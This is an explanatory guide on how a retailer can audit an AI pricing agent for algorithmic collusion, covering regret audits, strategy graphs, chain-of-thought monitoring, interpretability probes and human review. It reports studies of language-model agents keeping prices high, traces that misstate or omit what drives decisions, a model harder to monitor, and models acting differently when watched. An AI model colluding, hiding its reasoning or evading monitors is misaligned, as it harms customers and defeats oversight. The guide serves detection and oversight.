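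The comparison between markets is the most convincing part of the study, because software that only predicted demand better should have raised margins at isolated stations too. But the researchers identified the software's users by their pricing, so they may have included stations that changed their pricing for another reason. They also couldn't see whether stations in the same market used the same software, so the results don't show whether separate algorithms learned to avoid competing or a shared product coordinated the stations. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

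The retailer can run a more reliable version of this study on itself, because it knows exactly when its agent started pricing each product. It could give the agent a random selection of products first and compare their margins with the rest, separately for products that rivals also sell and products they don't. If margins rose by 4% on products without a rival seller and by 15% on products with one, the retailer would need to explain the extra 11 percentage points.

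### The regret audit

Screens give warning signs, but they don't define competitive behaviour. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a definition that an auditor can check using one seller's records. Under this definition, a competing seller takes whatever profit is available at its rivals' current prices. A seller's regret is the extra profit it could have earned by systematically replacing one of its prices with another.

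Suppose a product costs a shop $6 per unit. At $10 the shop sells 100 units a day and makes $400 in profit. At $8 it would have sold 260 units and made $520, so its regret from charging $10 is $120 a day.

The general formula is:

**Calibrated regret = the maximum, over all replacement rules σ, of (1 ÷ T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]**

**where uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p)**

Here T is the number of pricing rounds, pₜ is the seller's price in round t, and c is its unit cost. xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price p, given its rivals' actual prices. A replacement rule σ swaps prices consistently, for example by charging $8 every time the seller had charged $10. If the seller is learning to compete, its average regret should approach zero as T grows. In practice, an auditor checks whether regret is below a chosen threshold.

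The rule can replace each price separately, which makes the audit harder to pass than a comparison with one fixed price. Suppose the shop charges $10 on weekdays, as above, and $12 at weekends, when it sells 200 units a day and makes a daily profit of $1,200. Its weekly profit is $4,400.

| Price | Weekday sales | Weekday profit | Weekend sales | Weekend profit | Weekly profit at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
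| $8 | 260 | $520 | 350 | $700 | $4,000 |
| $10 | 100 | $400 | 250 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| $12 | 30 | $180 | 200 | $1,200 | $3,300 |

No single price would have earned more than $4,400, so the shop would pass the easier test. But replacing only its $10 price with $8 would have earned $5,000, so the shop's calibrated regret is $600 a week, or about $86 a day. The shop clearly knows that weekends are different, and the audit requires it to use that knowledge to compete on weekdays too. Hartline, Wang and Zhang's later paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), shows that the easier test can be too weak even without such information, because one seller can manipulate another's algorithm into charging high prices while both pass.

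The audit treats rivals' prices as fixed, so a shop can't justify a high price by saying that a cut would have started a price war. When both kettle shops charge $30, each could earn $39 more that day by charging $27, so both have regret. Their regret is zero when both charge $25, because neither could earn more by changing its price. The audit is stricter than current competition law, which generally lets a shop consider how its rivals will react, so a shop can fail the audit without breaking the law.

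Passing doesn't guarantee a low price either. If the rival charges $30, the retailer's most profitable response is about $27. The retailer would have no regret at that price, even though customers would pay less if both shops competed. The rival would fail the audit, but the retailer can't run it on the rival.

### When the auditor doesn't know the cost

An outside auditor may know only that a seller's costs fall within some range. Hartline and colleagues therefore calculate regret at every cost in the range and use the lowest result, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.

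This can allow a high price to pass the audit. In the $10 example, regret is $120 at the true cost of $6. It falls to $40 if the auditor assumes a cost of $6.50, and to zero at $7. An auditor who considers $7 plausible would have to pass the shop.

The 2025 paper demonstrates the problem with two simulated Q-learning programs. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost of 0.1, but at only about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor allowed for costs as high as 0.3.

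The retailer doesn't have this problem when it audits itself, because it knows what it paid for the kettle, but it still has to choose the right cost. If it has only ten kettles left and expects to sell them all at $30 next week, the cost of selling one today for $25 is the $30 sale it gives up, not the $20 it paid. An audit that used $20 would wrongly show regret.

### Prices the agent never tries

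The hardest number to obtain is how many units the shop would have sold at a price it didn't charge. If the agent has charged $10 every day for a year, the shop can't tell from its records that it would have sold 260 units at $8.

The 2024 audit deals with this by requiring the seller to choose prices partly at random, giving every possible price some chance in every round. For each round, the log must include the probability of each price, the price charged and the quantity sold. The auditor then gives rarer prices more weight. Suppose $8 has a 1% chance of being chosen and the seller sells 260 units in a round priced at $8. The auditor divides 260 by 0.01 and records 26,000 for that round, and records zero for every round with a different price. Averaged over many rounds, these figures come to about 260.

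An agent built on a language model usually returns a price without giving the probability of each possible price. The retailer could add separate software that replaces 10% of the agent's prices with a random choice from ten prices within the agent's usual limits, so that each of the ten has at least a 1% chance of being used. This reduces profit somewhat but improves the retailer's estimates of demand.

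The refined audit from 2025 lets a competitive seller pass without trying every price. For a price that the seller had no chance of charging, the auditor makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with the records, that the seller would have sold as many units as at the next lower price it did use. Suppose the shop sometimes charges $7 and sells 300 units at that price, but never charges $8. The auditor assumes that it would also have sold 300 units at $8, for a profit of $600, and calculates a regret of $200 instead of $120. A competitive seller may therefore still fail if it tries too few prices.

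### How much data the audit needs

Hartline and colleagues also calculate how many rounds are enough for a reliable result:

**T = 2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × p̄ ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²**

Here k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest possible price, r is the regret threshold, α is the acceptable chance of error and π is the lowest probability assigned to any price. The formula measures sales on a scale from 0 to 1. With that many rounds, the audit will probably pass a seller whose regret is below r and fail one whose regret is above 2r.

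The audit needs about 1.7 billion rounds when there are ten prices, each with at least a 1% chance of being chosen, a 5% chance of error and a threshold of one-tenth of the highest price. At the retailer's rate of 20,000 price changes a day, that would take more than 230 years, even if all 5,000 products had identical demand.

The number is so large partly because the guarantee holds however demand changes, and partly because the rare prices make the estimates very noisy. If a price with a 1% chance comes up twice in 100 rounds, the estimate of its sales doubles. In practice, an audit can be informative with much less data than the guarantee requires. The 2025 simulation used a million rounds, which would still take the retailer's agent 50 days across its whole shop.

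A more practical option is to test one replacement at a time. Suppose the retailer suspects that $8 would earn more than $10 and randomly assigns one of the two prices to each of the next 100 days. If daily profit has a standard deviation of about $150, the estimated difference in daily profit between the two prices would have a standard error of about $30. A true difference of $120 would be four times that, so the retailer would be very likely to detect it. The retailer would learn nothing about other prices or products, and rivals may react to the changes.

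Regret is easier to measure for a purchasing agent, because the quotes it rejected are still in the records. If it bought 100 chargers at $6 each while it had an equally good offer at $5.50, its regret on that order was $50.

### Examining the algorithm instead

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Joseph Harrington proposes investigating the algorithm itself instead. Investigators would look for prohibited properties by reading the source code or by running the algorithm on artificial inputs. Clark and Ershov give the example of flagging an algorithm that punishes rivals' price cuts in order to keep prices high.

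In their 2024 paper, Hartline and colleagues object both to inspecting an algorithm's code and to testing the algorithm. Experts would need a lot of time to read the code, which might also contain trade secrets. The code of a neural network also reveals little about its behaviour. Tests can cover only a tiny share of the situations an algorithm might face, and a dishonest company could design software to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

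The objection to reading code clearly applies to language models, and it may apply to simpler software too. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a program can learn to keep prices high without containing any code intended to do so.

Auditing past prices has the opposite problem, which weakens the objection to testing. If two agents have charged $30 for a year and neither has cut its price, the records can't show how either would respond if the other did. A tester can find out by simulating a cut. The regret audit is better at showing whether the real price was competitive, so the retailer has good reason to use both.

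Hartline and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that the law could require every pricing algorithm to pass their audit, without proof of harm in each case. Courts or regulators would still need to examine the market to decide which costs are plausible. This would be a new legal rule, so for now the retailer can use the audit as an internal check, but passing it gives no legal protection.

### Strategy graphs

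*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a newer method, which requires more access than auditing past prices but less than reading the code. The auditor freezes every seller's pricing policy so that it stops learning, then records the price each policy would set in every possible situation. The auditor doesn't need the source code, the training data, past prices or an estimate of demand.

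Suppose two shops can each charge $25, $27 or $30, and each bases its next price only on the last pair of prices. The auditor draws each of the nine possible pairs as a point, with an arrow to the pair that would follow it. If the shops compete, all nine arrows might lead straight to the point where both charge $25. If they collude at $30 and punish price cuts, most arrows lead to the point where both charge $25, and the arrow from there leads back to the point where both charge $30. The punishment creates a bottleneck that the auditor can see even without knowing which prices each point represents.

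The two most useful measures are maximum betweenness, which counts how many points have a route through the busiest bottleneck, and attractor in-degree, which counts the arrows leading directly to the place where prices settle. In this example, collusion raises maximum betweenness from 1 to 8 and lowers attractor in-degree from 9 to 2. A third measure is the average number of steps needed to reach the final prices.

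Eschenbaum and Meylahn compared these measures with the profit-gain index in 1,800 simulations of two Q-learning programs. The correlations were 0.67 for maximum betweenness, −0.67 for attractor in-degree and 0.57 for the average number of steps. Each of the first two measures accounts for a little under half of the variation in the index. The researchers don't set a cutoff between competitive and collusive policies, so the method can rank cases for investigation but has no known error rate as a classifier.

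These measures can miss collusion and can also give false alarms. They miss collusion in which a single price cut leads to permanent punishment, although the programs rarely learned this. False alarms arose when the researchers paired programs that had trained against different rivals. Collusion broke down, but bottleneck scores often stayed high.

The method also isn't ready for the retailer's agent. When two programs each choose from 15 prices and remember one round, there are only 225 situations to check. If they remembered 100 rounds, as some language-model agents do, there would be about 10²³⁵. The agent may give different answers to the same input, which the method doesn't allow for. And the retailer couldn't draw the graph by itself, because half of the information comes from its rival's agent.

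### False alarms, delays and shared software

An agent that prices badly can have about as much regret as one that colludes. Suppose the rival charges $25 for the kettle and the retailer's agent charges $22. The retailer earns $64 a day when it could have earned $100, so its regret is $36. A shop colluding at $30 has a similar regret of $39, but the agent's mistake benefits customers. The retailer should therefore check whether the more profitable price is higher or lower than the one it charged, because only a lower one suggests weak competition. Hartline and colleagues are less concerned about false alarms from poor learning, because a seller has no good business reason to use an algorithm that fails to optimise.

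Mistakes about demand are harder to notice. The $120 regret in the earlier example is correct only if the shop would have sold 260 units at $8. If it would have sold 195, its profit would have been $390, and $10 was the better price. A retailer that relies on a demand model instead of random price changes should recalculate regret with lower and higher estimates of sales.

Problems can also take a long time to appear. In a working-paper version of the German study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins didn't start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. A retailer that monitored its agent closely for only the first three months could miss a similar change. Averaging over a long period can also delay detection. If an agent competes for 11 months and then colludes for one, with a regret of $39 a day during that month, its average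 for the year is only about $3 a day. The retailer should calculate regret for recent weeks as well as for the whole period.

The most serious limitation is that price records can't reliably distinguish shared software from a conspiracy. If the retailer and a rival both raise the price of a kettle from $25 to $28 on the same three days in a month, the prices alone won't show whether they reacted to the same news, share a vendor or made a secret agreement. Xu, Wu and colleagues warn in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) that audits of price levels can miss coordination entirely, and that lawful common operation and conspiracy can look alike in the data.

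Competitive algorithms can also learn from each other without anyone arranging it. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that a broad class of learning algorithms can't always avoid generating information that is valuable to the players. They argue that rules against all implicit information exchange would therefore also ban algorithms that compete properly, and they criticise California's and New York's new laws on this basis. But the proof relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets. It also concerns information that arises from the learning itself, not confidential data that a vendor passes from one client to another.

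### Which data only the retailer or an authority has

| Data | Who can use it | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's costs, stock and planned promotions | The retailer, or an authority that demands it | Whether the price made sense for this shop |
| The price the agent proposed before any limit or employee changed it | The retailer, if it keeps the record | Whether the agent or something else caused the final price |
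| Rivals' public prices | Anyone | How quickly each shop responds to the others |
| Rivals' costs, sales and agents | An authority | Whether rivals also gave up profitable price cuts |
| The vendor's full client list and data flows | An authority, unless the vendor discloses them | Whether competitors shared software or confidential data |
| Private messages between companies | An authority | Whether anyone agreed to keep prices high |

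The retailer has an advantage in auditing its own agent because it knows its own costs and can deliberately vary its prices. It can't safely ask rivals for their costs or sales to fill gaps in its data.

Only an authority can legally require all the companies in a market to provide their records for comparison. *Algorithmic Collusion and Scrutiny* (2020) considers how this could work in Australia, whose competition authority can already compel businesses to provide information. The article proposes also letting the authority test algorithms for anticompetitive effects and request data before it suspects a particular company.

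The retailer can correct its own prices without waiting for an authority to act. If its records show that a lower price would have earned more, it can cut the price without knowing why its rivals charge so much.

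## Reading the agent's reasoning and looking inside the model

The online retailer's records may show that a lower price would have earned more, but they don't show why the agent kept the kettle at $30. Many agents produce text that seems to explain their decisions. A language model often works through a problem in writing before it acts, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought. For the kettle, the agent might write that the rival charges $30, that a cut to $27 would increase today's sales, and that the rival would probably match the cut.

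Compliance staff like traces because they resemble the emails in which managers explain their prices, which cartel investigators have long relied on. A trace is also in plain language and comes before the decision. But managers write emails to inform someone, while a model's reasoning is shaped by training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that training favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. This encourages the model to write down steps it needs, but not to give a complete account of them.

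The agent also produces too much reasoning for staff to read. If each of its 20,000 daily price changes came with 200 words of reasoning, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 267 hours to read one day's traces. The retailer would have to use another language model as a monitor and have staff read whatever it flags.

### Two ways a trace can mislead

The agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its action. For example, the agent might raise the kettle's price and write that demand is strong, when it would have raised the price anyway because the rival did. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three versions of this problem. The model may justify an answer it had already settled on, the text may help the model compute without describing the computation, or the wording may carry a hidden meaning. No single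 test detects all three, and Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a comprehensive set of tests.

The retailer can check a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the agent writes that it raised the price because only ten kettles were left, the retailer can rerun the decision 30 times with ten kettles in stock and 30 times with 500. If the average price is the same, low stock probably wasn't the reason.

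A trace can also be accurate and contain nothing that looks unlawful. An agent that writes "a cut would start a price war, so keep $30" may be describing its behaviour accurately. A lawyer searching the trace for contact with a rival would find none, and the price is probably legal. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to bad behaviour. This is often the case in pricing, because $30 looks like an ordinary price for a kettle.

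### A study of nine pricing agents

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether agents with accurate reasoning traces also set competitive prices. They put nine language models in simulated markets with two sellers, and eight of them in markets with three. Every seller in a market used the same model. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the agents saw their own last price, their rivals' last prices and their total profit. Lee and Park told the agents to maximise long-run profit and to reason step by step before setting each price. In a second version of the prompt, they added a reminder that a lower price may attract a competitor's customers.

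The researchers compared this reasoning with the agents' behaviour in two ways:

- **Influences.** With two sellers, a separate language model listed every cause and effect that an agent mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting its own. Statistical tests then showed which of these links appeared in the data, mainly by asking whether past values of one number helped predict another. A score of 1 means that the stated and observed links matched completely.
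- **Stance.** The researchers classified each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral from its wording. They classified each price as competitive if it was below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was above and neutral if it was about the same. A gap of 0 means that the two patterns were identical, and 1 means they had nothing in common.

With three sellers, they compared which rivals each agent mentioned with which rivals' prices helped predict its own.

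The table shows the profit-gain index, where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits, next to the two comparisons from the two-seller markets.

| Model | Index, two sellers (reported) | Index, two sellers (recalculated) | Index, three sellers (reported) | Match on influences | Gap in stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
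| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −1.30 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | −1.38 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −1.67 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.91 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The recalculation is necessary because the reported two-seller scores are too high. Some rounds scored 1.161, although the maximum should be 1. The article's benchmark profits, 0.183 for competition and 0.316 for monopoly, omit the price sensitivity of 0.25 specified for the market. Including it raises them to about 0.223 and 0.337. On the article's scale, competitive sellers would therefore score about 0.30 and a perfect cartel would score 1.161, exactly the highest score in the data. The three-seller benchmarks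 are close to correct.

The main finding still holds after this correction. GPT-5 had the best match between stated and observed influences in both kinds of market, yet its profits were above the competitive level in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profits and one of the lowest matches, but its stated stance was close to its actual one. Across the nine models in two-seller markets, the match and the index had no statistically significant relationship (rank correlation −0.30, p = 0.43), so an accurate trace is not evidence that an agent is competing.

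Lee and Park also report that a third seller reduced collusion for all three proprietary models (the two Claude models and GPT-5), but this finding is weaker. After the correction, adding a third seller clearly lowers the index only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The index barely changes for GPT-5 and rises for Claude Haiku 4.5. With three to five runs per prompt and large differences between runs, the smaller changes may be due to chance.

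### Why the study's title goes too far

According to the article's subtitle, monitoring traces "cannot detect collusion" by pricing agents. Lee and Park didn't test this, because they never gave the traces to a monitor and asked it which agents were colluding. They measured whether the traces were accurate, and an accurate trace can be what lets a monitor catch an agent. They acknowledge that a regulator could identify coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone.

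A simple keyword search of the agents' reasoning traces might have separated some of the most and least collusive agents in this sample. The Claude agents wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly. The six open models' traces contained no cooperative language, and after the correction, all six earned profits below the competitive level in the two-seller markets. The article doesn't report how well such a search would have worked for GPT-5.

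The measures work poorly when collusion is stable. If two agents keep the kettle at $30 for 300 rounds, neither price changes, so the statistics can't show that one depends on the other. An agent that accurately writes that it is watching its rival would get a poor score. This may explain part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's low match, since its prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds in a typical three-seller run. The stance measure would also classify two agents that both charge $30 as neutral.

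The agents were prompted to write out their reasoning, which may differ from the trace that a newer reasoning model writes before it answers.

Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a monitor the traces from 100 colluding and 100 competing agents, with and without the prices, and counting how many it classified correctly. Until someone does, the study supports the more modest conclusion in its abstract, that reading traces isn't enough by itself to prevent algorithmic collusion. The retailer should still audit its prices.

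### How informative traces are in 2026

Until September 2026, the evidence from AI laboratories was mostly encouraging. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations described traces as a useful but fragile opportunity for oversight (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). That October, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate whether people could follow a trace and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems.

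OpenAI's December 2025 study tested monitors in 24 environments. In some of them, researchers added a hint to a question and asked a monitor whether the hint had influenced the answer. In almost all 24, a monitor that read the model's reasoning trace did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. OpenAI reported in March 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, that models had little ability to control their traces when asked.

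OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was harder to monitor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces are shorter and less informative than its predecessor's, and more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared traces of the same length. In one set of health questions, however, a change the researchers had introduced influenced Astra's answers, while the trace gave a reason that looked unrelated to that change. A pricing agent that did this might follow a rival's price but write only about demand in its trace.

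OpenAI says it didn't intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning traces remained readable, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

Independent tests have produced similar results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that without writing down any working, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was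 about six minutes. Pricing a kettle is a different kind of task, but it probably takes a person less than 40 minutes, so a model like Astra may be able to do it without writing down its reasoning.

The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. But Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that additional training can make traces more informative. This worked on all three of the tested models whose traces had become harder to monitor. Only someone who can train the model can do this, so the retailer would depend on the developer to do it.

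### What a customer can see

Most of this research used complete traces, which customers may never receive. Developers of proprietary models generally show customers a summary of the reasoning or nothing. They worry that competitors could train models on the full text and that it might contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman found only limited cases of developers sharing full traces with outsiders, such as a pilot assessment by the evaluator METR. The EU's code of practice requires reports on monitorability, but those go to the AI Office (The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026)).

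The retailer should therefore ask its vendor whether it will receive full traces, summaries or neither. Summarizing a trace can remove further information. If the trace mentions both low stock and a possible price war, a one-sentence summary might mention only the stock. If the agent is built on an open-weight model, the vendor can provide the full trace if it agrees to share it.

Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. In a December 2025 study, OpenAI found that follow-up questions helped monitors, but helped less when the monitor saw only the model's answer and not the new reasoning trace.

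The retailer's compliance staff can still use traces as leads to investigate. If a rival's unpublished promotion appears in a trace, that is a good reason to check the data feeds that day. But staff should never close an investigation because a trace contains only public prices, since that doesn't show that the feeds are free of rivals' unpublished information.

### What interpretability can do

One of the simplest interpretability methods is a probe, a small statistical model that predicts something from the numbers inside a language model.

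Suppose a vendor wants to know when its pricing agent avoids a price cut because it expects retaliation. Researchers could collect 500 simulated decisions in which a rival punishes every cut and 500 in which the rival can't respond. They would record the model's internal numbers during each decision and fit a probe to tell the two groups apart. They could then use the probe on real decisions, including those with no reasoning trace.

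Even a good probe could produce many false alarms. If expected retaliation affects 200 of the agent's 20,000 daily decisions, a probe that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce 180 correct flags and 990 false alarms. Only about 15% of its flags will be right. The probe would be more useful for finding products that it flags repeatedly than for judging a single price.

A probe may also have learned to recognise something else, such as any mention of a rival. Researchers can check this by weakening the internal pattern that the probe detects and rerunning the decision. If the price falls from $30 to $26, expected retaliation was probably keeping it high. If the price stays at $30, the pattern may not have affected the decision.

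These methods can provide evidence about what a model is pursuing, but not a complete explanation. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

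OpenAI describes reading traces and interpretability as complementary because each has blind spots. The Astra system card names monitoring a model's internal activity as a possible alternative to reading its traces, and stresses that audits need to examine more than the traces.

All of this requires the model's weights. The developer of a proprietary model has them, but the vendor and the retailer usually don't. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, though few retailers employ people who know how. A retailer can more realistically ask the vendor whether anybody has examined the model's pricing decisions, what they looked for and how often their method was wrong. The retailer would need to ask again whenever the model changed, because a probe fitted to one version may not work on the next.

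### Which questions need a view inside

Interpretability could show a deployer what an agent is pursuing, which other evidence shows only indirectly. One agent might charge $30 because it predicts strong demand, and another because it is trying to avoid a price war. If demand falls, the first should cut its price, but the second may not.

Looking inside the model can also give a business warning about situations that nobody has tested. The AI Security Institute found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, 凤凰网 reports. If the retailer's agent competed in all 30 simulated runs, looking inside the model might show whether it had recognised the simulation. If it had, that wouldn't prove that it will collude in the real market, but it would make the test results less reassuring.

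Most of the retailer's questions don't require this kind of evidence:

| Question | Best available evidence | Does it need a view inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent receive a rival's confidential data? | Logs, data feeds and the vendor's records | No |
| Can the agent spend more than $5,000 on an order? | Permissions and spending caps | No |
| Did it advertise a false discount? | Past prices and sales records | No |
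| Would a lower price have earned more? | Costs, sales and a regret audit | No |
| Does it punish a rival's price cut? | A simulated cut | No, for the cases tested |
| Is it avoiding cuts because it fears retaliation? | Tests that change how the rival responds | It would help |
| Why did it refuse a particular person credit? | A scoring model that people can explain | Yes, if a language model made the decision |
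| What will it do in a situation unlike any tested? | Varied tests and strict limits | It would help, but couldn't settle the question |

The legal duties described earlier mostly concern questions that can be answered without looking inside the model, such as what the customer saw or where the data came from. The clearest exception is when someone is entitled to the reasons for a decision about them. Neither a reasoning trace nor a probe reliably provides those reasons.

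There is still a reasonable argument for requiring more. *Suspicious Minds*, by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) in the legal publication *Lawfare*, argues that progress in AI capabilities can't come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise the systems. For pricing, this duty would make most sense for developers, since the retailer can't explain its agent's internal reasoning.

Suppose legislators prohibited agents from keeping prices high to avoid retaliation. The retailer could run tests in which the rival can't respond, but a regulator might object that the live agent behaves differently. Evidence from inside the model could help settle the dispute, and the retailer would have to get it from the developer.

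## Reviewing decisions, stopping the agent and keeping records

The online retailer will probably never see inside the model, so it needs people who check what the agent has done and can stop it. Regulators also expect a human check. But employees can read only a small share of 20,000 price changes a day, and in experiments people miss many of the faults in what they review.

### What a random sample can find

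Suppose 0.1% of the agent's price changes are unlawful, or 20 a day. An employee who checks 200 changes at random has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of finding at least one unlawful price. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 checks a day, which is 25 hours of work at 30 seconds each.

Daily samples of 200 add up to 3,000 checks after 15 days, so the retailer will probably find a persistent fault in about two weeks. By then the agent will have posted 300 unlawful prices.

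A sample with no faults in it is weaker evidence than it looks. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication:

**Highest plausible fault rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases checked without finding a fault**

The rule gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval and works for more than 30 cases. If the fault rate is p, the chance that n cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. After 200 clean checks, up to 1.5% of the agent's prices could still be unlawful, or 300 a day. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, or 20 a day.

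These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every unlawful price. A reviewer who recognises only half of them needs twice as many checks to reach the same conclusion.

### Where to direct the checks

The retailer is much more likely to find an unlawful price if it knows where faults tend to occur. Suppose 1,000 of the daily changes advertise a discount, and 16 of the 20 unlawful prices are among them. If the employee uses all 200 checks on this group, the chance of finding at least one rises from 18% to 97%. Moving 50 of the checks to the other 19,000 changes lowers it to 93%. Those 50 have only a 1% chance of finding one of the other four unlawful prices on any given day, but they are the retailer's only way to find faults that nobody predicted.

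If the retailer can define a fault exactly, software can check every price for it. A program that compares each advertised "was" price with past sales would catch all 16 false discounts on the day they appeared, if the sales records are correct. The employee can then spend the time on cases that need judgement.

Some ordinary review should remain when AI flags cases for checking, because it also finds errors in cases without a flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment checks in the US food assistance program. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by combining the flags with ordinary review. Even when AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 met the target with flagged cases alone and 27 with both.

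### Why case review misses coordination

Reviewers can't detect that two agents have stopped competing by sampling individual prices, because each price looks ordinary. For example, a reviewer can check that a kettle's $30 price is accurate, above cost and within the agent's limits, but prices set by agents that have stopped competing will pass all three checks.

Sampling also hides patterns that span many decisions. The agent changes the kettle's price four times a day, so a reviewer who checks 1% of all changes will see that kettle about once every 25 days. That is too seldom to show that the agent follows every price rise by a rival within the hour. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself.

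The retailer should have someone review whole product histories, with a month of its own prices next to its rivals' public prices and its costs. Sampling more single prices wouldn't help much. The retailer can use the screens and regret audits described earlier to choose which products to review.

### How well people oversee agents

The largest recent experiment suggests that people who approve an agent's actions one at a time miss most dangerous ones. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of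 the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But by the company's figures, human approval would have added little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. A retailer that pays a tired employee to review what an automated filter lets through may be getting almost no extra protection.

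People did somewhat better in a smaller study with fewer decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They were more careful when the consequences were obvious. Thirty of 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven allowed a public post about the user's travels.

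Another group in the study first wrote standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" over "allow" or "never" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the 40% figure. Still, a retailer whose policy is to ask a manager when in doubt leaves many decisions to be made case by case.

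Confidence is a poor sign that someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible tests didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better sign, since they took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't.

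A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect came in the task right after a failure, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the retailer should expect extra care after an incident to fade.

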